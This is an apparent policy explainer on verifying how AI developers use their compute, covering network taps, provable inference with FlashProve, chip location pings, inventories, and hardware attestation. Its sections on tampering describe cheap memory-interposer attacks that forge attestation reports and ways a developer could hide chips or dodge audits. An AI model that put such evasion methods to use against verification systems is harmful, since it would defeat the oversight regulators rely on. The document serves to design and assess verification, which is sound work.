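It would change the amount of data, though. Each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of overhead, so the 200,000-GPU cluster would send out about seven petabytes a day at full load. The developer has to keep all of it for as long as the rules require. Cankaya and colleagues consider the storage a negligible part of a data centre's cost. But they assume that the cluster sends out at least as much data as it receives, and a coding agent may read an entire program to change three lines.

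Taps on the links between AI chips would capture the numbers that chips exchange while they compute, which would make hidden training very difficult. There is too much traffic to store in full for long, so the developer would have to regenerate it on request, which again requires repeating the computation exactly. Cankaya and colleagues leave these taps to later work.

Network taps don't capture traffic between a model and an agent that run inside one machine. This gap grows as machines get larger, and a single Vera Rubin rack has room for a large model and a team of agents working with it. But the agents would need code to work on and somewhere to deliver their results, and those files would cross the taps around the rack. If the verifier sampled one of these files, the developer would have to explain which declared job had produced it.

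### FlashProve: a proof in place of a re-run

A sealed facility is expensive to build and guard, and the developer has to bring its most valuable weights into it. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that doesn't need such a facility. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The researchers, from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, suggest several uses, including internal security and checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

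FlashProve produces a *zkSNARK*, a short proof that a computation was correct. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or learning its secret inputs, which in this case are the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. For each request, a GPU then reruns the exchange and produces a proof that the committed model gave that reply. The developer could not produce a valid proof if it had used a cheaper model or if an attacker had altered the response on the way.

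The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

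That is a big improvement on earlier systems. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) compares it with VerInf, which took about 14.3 hours to prove a computation of 1,000 tokens on the same model and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof, about 5,000 times larger. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine and the tasks differed, so the speeds aren't directly comparable.

Producing a proof still takes far more GPU time than producing the response. It took about 72 times as much as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary system was at its busiest. A company that proved every response would need dozens of GPUs making proofs for every GPU producing responses.

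Random sampling reduces the extra computing to a reasonable level. Proving one request in 1,000 would add 7–9% to the developer's inference computing, and proving one in 10,000 would add under 1%. *A system overview* expects companies and governments to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a model of Maverick's size, auditing 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 a little over eight hours.

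For internal use, a bigger obstacle is FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. That is enough for a short question to a chatbot, but a coding agent often reads many thousands of tokens before it changes anything. Until the limit rises, FlashProve could check only a small and unrepresentative part of what agents do.

The proof also covers only the weights, a prompt and a reply. It doesn't show when the model ran or on which chips, whether the request came from a customer or an employee, or what else the company was running. A developer could provide proofs for every customer request and none for its own agents. Network taps would have to fill this gap. The verifier would pick a hash recorded by a tap, and the developer would have to provide a proof for the exchange behind it. FlashProve was built for users, who already know the prompt and reply. In an audit, the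 developer might still have to show the auditor the text of an internal request or put it through a sealed facility.

An auditor also needs to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve includes two such checkers, a fast one for daily use and a slow reference version written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The researchers proved in Lean that the slow checker accepts only what the protocol's main theorem allows, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

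Developers have their own reasons to want this technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an event page from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions protection against insiders who tamper with a model after its deployment. A company whose AI agents write most of its code should worry about such tampering. Developers who want this protection could fund the engineering that outside verification needs. Unlike the demand for private chatbots, this motive applies directly to internal models.

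*A system overview* proposes starting with re-execution in a sealed facility, which proofs may replace once they are good enough. The developer's earlier commitments would still be valid after the change. If the developer has to keep its records, a verifier could check a hash from this year using the better proofs available in a few years, and anyone considering cheating today would have to take that later check into account.

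### Inference first, or training as well

Both methods are furthest along for inference, and people working on verification disagree about how much to focus on it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two goals. *Inference-only verification* would establish that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a pause on training. *Training verification* would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations, so some training could continue. Lui cites *AI 2040*, whose verification plan proposes inference first and training later. She thinks inference-only work is useful but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it.

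There is a strong technical case for starting with inference, because each request is a small, separate job that a few chips can repeat in seconds, and the verifier can check the weights against a fixed list of permitted ones. Training is one long calculation in which every step depends on the one before. A developer could save the model at regular intervals and let the verifier re-run one stretch between two saved versions, but re-running ten minutes of training on 10,000 chips would take a facility with 100 chips about 17 hours. Using fewer chips would also change the order of the additions, so the result would probably not match the original exactly.

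There is also a political case for verification. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them reopen. A tool that can only confirm inference is enough for that, because companies could keep serving customers.

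*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes measures that would make secret training on such clusters very hard. Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes would erase a partly trained model before the developer could copy all of it to other machines. Re-running outputs strictly enough to cut the hidden channel below 0.01% of its capacity would stop the developer from sneaking out the scored attempts that reinforcement learning needs. That limit is 50 times stricter than the 0.5% in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. On their worst-case figures, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take about four months instead of under three days. The author thinks either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that a way around them would take at least a year to develop.

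For internal use, though, inference-only verification covers less than most proposals call for. It fits the approved-models claim well, and it could help with the date and monitoring claims on clusters that only run finished models. But a company under a cap on capabilities research is still allowed to train, so its research cluster could not comply with an inference-only rule. Checking the share claim requires verifying training, or at least confirming that the training jobs in the log are the ones that ran. Lui's caution therefore seems right where the aim is to slow research rather than stop it.

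Under a pause that allowed only inference, permitted models could still work as research agents. The guess of at least a year assumes that AI does not rapidly speed up research, but a pause would be meant to prevent that speed-up. The agents couldn't test most of their ideas without training something, which would slow them considerably. How much it would slow them depends on how many chips the company could use for experiments somewhere without taps.

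## Location checks and chip inventories: confirming that all chips are counted

Taps and re-runs only cover chips the verifier knows about. To rule out hidden chips, the verifier also needs a complete list of the chips the developer uses (an *inventory*) and a way to confirm it. Part of the technology for this is already in commercial use, because the US government wants to know whether exported AI chips end up in China.

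### How a reply time limits the distance

The leading method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A *landmark*, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

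maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 2 ms puts the chip within about 200 km of the landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip replies to a landmark there within 2 ms, it can't be in China, which is more than 1,000 km away. A computer next to the landmark can't answer for a smuggled chip abroad, because it doesn't have the chip's key and forwarding the nonce to the chip would take too long.

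The true distance is usually well below the maximum. Cables don't run straight, routers hold packets briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and several landmarks can narrow down the area where the chip might be. (A strict bound would be somewhat larger, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond.)

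Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls and that attackers can fake them.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise explained the approach to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team considered physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria.

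The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and pings. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET therefore recommends pings as the main method, with inspectors following up on suspicious results.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET is less optimistic. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and thinks the method's shortcomings, including its imprecision, have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart.

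For export controls, a method with these flaws can still be worthwhile. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise says enforcement can't stop all smuggling and should aim to disrupt the large rings. A tool that helps find some of the missing chips would serve that aim. An inventory used to verify internal AI use has to meet a higher standard, because the chips it misses may be the ones doing the forbidden work.

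### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-end AI chips to include security mechanisms before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Eight House members introduced a version the same month, according to Reuters's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that its text does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

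By mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed the bill. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence authorisation act.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview, which MIT Technology Review published on 12 November.

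Foster also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. His account is therefore one supporter's recollection of private conversations, and Nvidia's actions since then are better evidence.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, in December 2025. It estimates the chips' locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026, 18 days after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Bloomberg described this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export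 compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Nvidia, the largest AI chip maker, plans to require location checks, so it is hard to call them infeasible. It is still reasonable to object that they are untested. Fleet Intelligence has been optional until now, so its record is little evidence of how it would perform against customers who want to deceive it. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence's signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to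 a company that refuses.

The software also covers only a small part of the chips in use. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even if all 100,000 were GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they would make up roughly 2% of that total.

### What a location adds for internal use

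A chip that stays where it should be will pass a location check even while it runs a forbidden model. Its location also doesn't show who is using it, since the user may be renting it from another continent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects to tracking for export controls partly because a location means little without context, and that objection applies even more strongly to verifying internal AI use.

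The checks can still help confirm an inventory. A signed reply shows that a listed chip exists and is genuine, and the delay shows that it is near the declared building. If the verifier pings all the listed chips at about the same time, a developer can't use one chip to fill two entries, and two companies can't both list the same chip at distant sites. Repeated pings would also reveal if someone moved 5,000 chips to another state.

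Shorter moves are harder to detect. If a location check is accurate only to 20 miles, a developer could move chips from a building with network taps to one across town that has none. One remedy is for machines to confirm that they are still next to each other. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly check for their neighbours, so that anyone who wanted to move one unnoticed would have to move all its neighbours too. This seems well suited to AI clusters, whose chips already have fast links to each other. These checks would not reveal where the cluster is, but pings could give the general area and an inspector could confirm the building.

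Pings also can't locate a chip that is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using them as a first check that triggers video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. A chip in a crate can't be used for research, so the auditor only has to confirm that the chips that don't respond are in their crates. This could still mean checking many crates at a developer that receives thousands of new chips a day.

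### Chips missing from the list

Location checks can test only the chips on the auditor's list, and a developer hiding a cluster would leave those chips off any list it supplied. The auditor therefore needs a list from another source. Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, so an auditor could start from their sales records, trace each chip through distributors and resellers, and compare the result with the chips on site.

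Epoch AI says Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Counting chips and comparing the total with customs records could reveal such a gap without any new hardware. The comparison wouldn't show where the missing chips went, but it would give investigators a specific question to ask.

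On site, the auditor has to pick entries from the list and look for those chips, which would expose any that the developer listed but doesn't have. The auditor also has to pick racks on the floor and look for their chips on the list, which would expose any that the developer has but didn't list. The second check matters more for finding hidden work, but it only helps in buildings the auditor can enter.

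A building that houses hidden chips could be hard to notice. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's figures. The 6% error in the earlier compute-accounting example equals 6,000 H100s, which would draw about 8 megawatts before cooling. OpenAI used about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. The 50 chips that might let a team use a new model early would draw about 64 kilowatts, and 50 of Nvidia's newest chips would not fill a single rack. A search for suspicious buildings is unlikely to find so few chips, so the auditor would have to rely on sales records or on someone inside the company reporting the violation.

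IAPS and CSET both want location checks paired with central records. IAPS proposes a chip registry, and CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times. For verifying internal AI use, these records may be more useful than the location checks themselves, because they give the auditor a list of chips that the developer didn't write.

However, the current plans would leave out most of the chips that matter here. The Chip Security Act covers chips for export, and Nvidia's new requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States. Neither covers chips that an American cloud company bought for an American developer and installed at a campus in Indiana. Extending a registry to domestic chips would be technically simple, but it would need a different legal basis because the chips never leave the country.

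Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which nobody could connect an advanced GPU without a valid licence. Like the licensing scheme described earlier for metering, this could limit the use of undeclared chips if the bill covered domestic chips. The rule would not affect chips already in data centres unless an update could add the licence check.

### Chips that belong to someone else

The owner of a chip is often not the company that uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. The last column below converts the 2.5% margin from the first section's share claim into the same unit:

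| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | 2.5% of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 44,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 40,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 30,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 25,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 15,000 |

Epoch AI based its estimates on disclosed power capacity, financial filings and analysis of data centres, which is about the best an outsider can do. Even for SpaceXAI, which has the narrowest range, the true figure could differ from the median by more than four times the margin. These estimates are too imprecise for an auditor to check a cap on research, so the auditor needs the companies' own records.

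The list would also go out of date quickly. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents to 1,743,000 during 2025, an average of about 3,700 a day. At that rate, a week-old list would have missed about 26,000, or 1.5% of the year-end fleet, which is more than half of the margin.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers in 2026. Anthropic used mainly Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. An auditor would need cooperation from all of these providers. A cloud company can also move a chip from one customer to another within hours, so the inventory has to record which customer had each chip during each hour.

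Rented chips are easier to audit in one respect, though, because the cloud provider keeps its own record of them. If Oracle's books showed 200,000 chips rented to OpenAI and OpenAI listed 190,000, one of them would have to explain the difference. To hide rented chips, a developer would need the provider's help or would have to rent through a subsidiary or contractor whose name the auditor doesn't recognise. The auditor could look for such arrangements by asking the large cloud providers to list all their large customers, including those with no apparent connection to the developer.

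SpaceX develops AI and also rents chips to two rivals, Anthropic and Google. Suppose it tells its auditor that Anthropic is using a hall, but Anthropic doesn't list that hall. Each company's records could look complete, even though neither counts the hall in its total. An auditor who sees only one company's records would miss this, which is a good reason to have one body compare every company's records.

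Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips owned by their parent companies, which also use them for other work, such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is wide largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its fleet. If an inventory covered only DeepMind's allocation, Google could lend DeepMind chips from the advertising business for a weekend. The auditor would therefore have to count the parent company's whole fleet, most of which has nothing to do with frontier AI.

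### Several kinds of chip

Nvidia's software can count only Nvidia's chips, so it would miss the Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips that Anthropic also uses. Epoch AI thinks that Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet, measured by power, at the end of 2025. It estimates that a single campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of them, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

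Other chip makers could build similar systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report in which two sources said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect them from theft. But if Google used this tracking for verification, it would be certifying the location of chips that it designs, owns and uses to develop AI. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and Google's multiple roles make that advice especially relevant to internal use.

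### Models running on other companies' chips

Cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI says it is debatable whether to count the chips used for this as the developer's, and the choice could change its estimates by around 10–25%. The developer may earn money from these chips without being able to switch them to research.

Whether a cloud partner's chips count toward a developer's total affects any cap that limits research to a share of the developer's compute. Suppose a developer controls 100,000 chips and a partner runs the developer's models on another 25,000. Under a 40% cap, the developer may use 40,000 chips for research if the partner's chips don't count, and 50,000 if they do. Leaving them out seems right when the developer can't redirect them, since counting them would allow the developer more research just because its product is popular on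 someone else's cloud. But the auditor still needs to see the partner's usage records, because the developer's staff could open an account there and use the hosted model for research.

A developer could also use a competitor's model, a loophole Lifland points out, and no inventory of the developer's own chips would reveal it. By the earlier figures for a large model, buying a billion tokens a day would be equivalent to having about 100 extra chips.

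Two developers could even let each other's research agents use their models, and both would truthfully report the work as serving customers. Their reported research shares would fall even though they did the same amount of research. To prevent this, the rules could require each developer to report separately any inference it sold to other AI developers, and count that inference towards the buyer's research unless the buyer shows that it was for something else. The seller's usage log would already contain the customer's key. A buyer that wanted to avoid the rule would go through a reseller, and the auditor would then have to follow payments through companies that have no AI chips.

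## Tamper resistance when the developer controls the hardware

Attestation, metering, network taps and location checks all depend on devices working as designed, but the developer may be able to physically open those devices. Chip makers built trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly to protect cloud customers from hostile software on rented servers, and those customers rely on the cloud company for physical security. When an auditor checks a developer's claims about internal AI use, that same developer may be responsible for the hardware's physical security.

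*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, treats attacks that require possession of the machine as out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of AI models, also excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that confidential virtual machines rely implicitly on trust in the cloud provider, but nothing in the attestation report ties it to that provider. An auditor could therefore receive a valid report without learning whether the server is in a guarded cloud facility or the developer's own workshop.

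OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would probably need help from a cloud company's staff to tamper with one. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so they probably wouldn't need that help. Even a cloud company may do little to prevent tampering if it has invested in the developer or depends on it for revenue.

### Three adversaries

A company can make its figures look better than they are without touching the hardware, by relabeling some research as product work or leaving a busy rack listed as idle. The people involved may not think of this as cheating.

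In *Part II* of their study of the FlexHEG guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne (2025) use the term "covert adversary" for a company that plans a violation and hides it from its regulator. Random sampling is meant to deter this kind of adversary. They think such a company would involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and would tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report as lost. Their example of corporate deception is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. That scheme lasted for years, so the fear of whistleblowers may protect regulators less than one would hope.

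A state that protects its developers can give them laboratories, intelligence officers and legal cover. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on a covert violation. The state might also help design the verification hardware and plant a weakness in it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together. It notes that they could secretly practise attacks on a copy of the equipment.

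Ansari instead sorts adversaries by resources into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Ansari expects commercial actors to look mostly for flaws in firmware and licence checks, and physical attacks to be realistic only for the better-resourced groups. But recent physical attacks have been so cheap that resources are no longer much of a barrier, so this expectation offers little reassurance about AI companies.

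### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The cheapest, Battering RAM, extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers and left no trace. Its equipment cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, broke the protection of Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the interposers for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, and newer servers use DDR5.

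TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a summary of their work, that the equipment cost under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000. They extracted signing keys from fully up-to-date Intel machines, which let them sign a report describing any software they liked. They also broke the newest version of AMD's protection, extracting signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

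The same attack undermined GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running workloads with no protection. They didn't have to break into the GPU, because Nvidia's system uses the processor's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. In the earlier example of a monitored coding agent, an auditor could receive perfect reports about the approved model and its monitor while the GPUs ran something else.

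*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes the most recent physical attack, which uses a small, cheap device to make a protected machine read old data as if it were new. The attack affects Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel's TDX it can forge attestation reports. Earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 memory was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

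Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), removing the weakness that TEE.fail and Battering RAM share would require new encryption hardware inside the processor. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable.

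Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in physically secure places. This is sensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. It helps much less with verifying a developer's internal AI use, because the developer may own the secure place.

These attacks all target Intel or AMD processors, so they don't carry over directly to racks such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which use Nvidia's own processors. That is only weak evidence that the racks are safer, because Nvidia publishes so little about how it protects them that flaws could easily go unreported.

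### Attacks that leave the server closed

An operator can sometimes extract secrets from a machine without opening it. *Side-channel attacks* infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or power use. Gloria Z lists several that have exposed protected memory or keys, and notes that fixing some of the quirks they exploit would make chips slower.

Many of these attacks worry cloud customers more than they should worry an auditor. If a developer reads its own model's weights out of a TEE, it learns nothing new. For verifying internal use, the dangerous attacks are those that steal a signing key or alter a program after its measurement. (An auditor who runs secret test questions inside the developer's TEE also has to worry about leaks.)

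Two attacks from 2026 fall into the dangerous group. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret of AMD's Milan server processors using software alone. Anyone with this secret should be able to sign as if the chip ran any firmware version, including a fully patched one. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two attacks that a host can use against the AMD confidential virtual machines it runs. Both expose data, and Mior also lets the host change memory and forge attestation reports.

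A genuine attestation report can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could silently redirect an attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's private AI service was among the affected systems. In an audit of internal use, a compliant server could answer the auditor's queries while employees work on a different one.

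An auditor can limit the damage from a stolen key by listing every processor and expecting a separate report from each. The developer would then need to steal a key from every server it wanted to lie about. With eight GPUs per server, hiding the work of 100 GPUs would require breaking into 13 servers, and hiding the work of 6,000 would require 750. The equipment would still be cheap, but breaking into that many servers would take many hours of work in view of cameras and colleagues.

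### Vendor keys and uninspectable chips

The auditor would still depend on the chip maker even if nobody opened a server. Gloria Z regards the vendor's keys as the hardest part of TEEs to accept. Anyone who holds a chip's factory-set secret, or who can certify a new key, can produce a valid report about software that never ran, even without having the chip. According to the AMD primer, users must also trust that AMD keeps its root keys safe, that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its factories put no backdoor in the silicon.

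The risk of a chip maker forging reports depends on the adversary. Nvidia has little reason to risk its business by forging reports for one customer. Google has the same conflict of interest as with location checks, because if it certified the keys on its own TPUs, it could in principle sign any claim about its own research. A state could order a chip maker in its territory to hand over keys, so a rival government would not accept that company's signature as proof.

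Chips can also be sabotaged earlier, during manufacture. *A system overview* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss it. Nobody can patch this kind of sabotage once the chip is in use. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip's integrity against a highly capable adversary.

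Ansari argues that supply-chain sabotage is a more serious threat from states than tampering with finished chips. Even a rich country is unlikely to be able to edit thousands of chips one by one, but a single change at the design stage or the factory affects a whole production run. A company trying to deceive its regulator would find supply-chain sabotage much harder, because it would have to corrupt a supplier years before it needed the backdoor.

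### Sealing the server

Processors will remain vulnerable to someone who can reach their memory, so one remedy is an enclosure that keeps people from reaching it unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure has sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and erases its keys or permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, because inspectors can look for the damage later. Stopping future misuse requires a tamper response, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught would open the enclosure anyway.

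Tamper evidence seems the better starting point for internal use because it is simpler, and a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of the loss of a working chip. The enclosure would have to contain the processor and its memory as well as the GPUs, because the published attacks obtain the processor's secrets without touching the GPU.

Existing enclosures suggest that good protection is possible on a small scale. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though someone had broken an older IBM model. But these devices protect cryptographic processors. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid carry away the heat without giving an attacker access.

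Repairs are the other difficulty. Enclosing a whole rack takes less redesign than enclosing each chip, but a rack contains more parts that can fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about nine times a day, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Every repair gives staff a legitimate reason to open a server. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside the enclosure so that it can stay closed after a few failures. Alternatively, an inspector could attend each repair and fit a new seal.

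They also think that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though nobody outside those governments knows what this would cost per device. Defeating one enclosure in a laboratory is much easier than defeating hundreds in a working data centre without anyone noticing.

### Guards and random inspection

*A system overview* treats physical security as a precondition for everything else. Cameras or guards would continuously record who enters the building and which devices they touch, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the equipment. The guards should come from different backgrounds so one party can't easily recruit the whole team.

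Random inspection works well against large violations. The table assumes a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and that an inspector who examines a tampered server always notices:

| GPUs whose reports are false | Tampered servers | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 750 | About 50 |
| 2,500 | 313 | About 120 |
| 50 | 7 | About 4,350 |

A small team could open 120 servers in a few weeks. Finding the seven servers that might let a team use a new model early would require opening more than a third of the fleet.

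The assumption that the inspector always notices tampering is strong. Battering RAM leaves no trace, and a developer that has stolen a signing key can remove the equipment and keep forging reports. An inspector who arrives the next day would find an ordinary server. A broken seal would still show that somebody had opened it, so inspections and seals are each much weaker alone. The seals also have to be attached before the server reaches the developer, because otherwise someone could steal the key before the server is sealed.

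Inspectors can't rely completely on seals. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people have apparently learned to defeat, although defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's machines would be hard to hide. They recommend combining several kinds of protection.

### Keys from irregularities, and open designs

No two chips come out of a factory exactly alike. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) measures tiny differences, such as in the electrical properties of individual memory cells, and turns them into a secret key. The chip can regenerate the key whenever it needs it, so the manufacturer doesn't have to choose and store a secret. A PUF can also derive the key from a conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure, so that drilling through the mesh changes the measurements and destroys the key.

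This reduces dependence on the vendor but doesn't end it. An auditor who receives a signature still has to know that the key belongs to a genuine AI chip and not to a computer imitating one, so somebody has to record each chip's public key at the factory, preferably with an outside witness. Petrie and Aarne add that generating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to react to some attacks. An attacker may also be able to read the key while the chip is using it.

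Open designs address a different part of the problem by letting anyone look for mistakes or backdoors. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the small security component that holds a chip's keys and checks its firmware. Gloria Z notes that some Chromebooks already contain open silicon of this kind, and she thinks openness could gradually spread to more of the hardware, as it did with the software that runs the internet.

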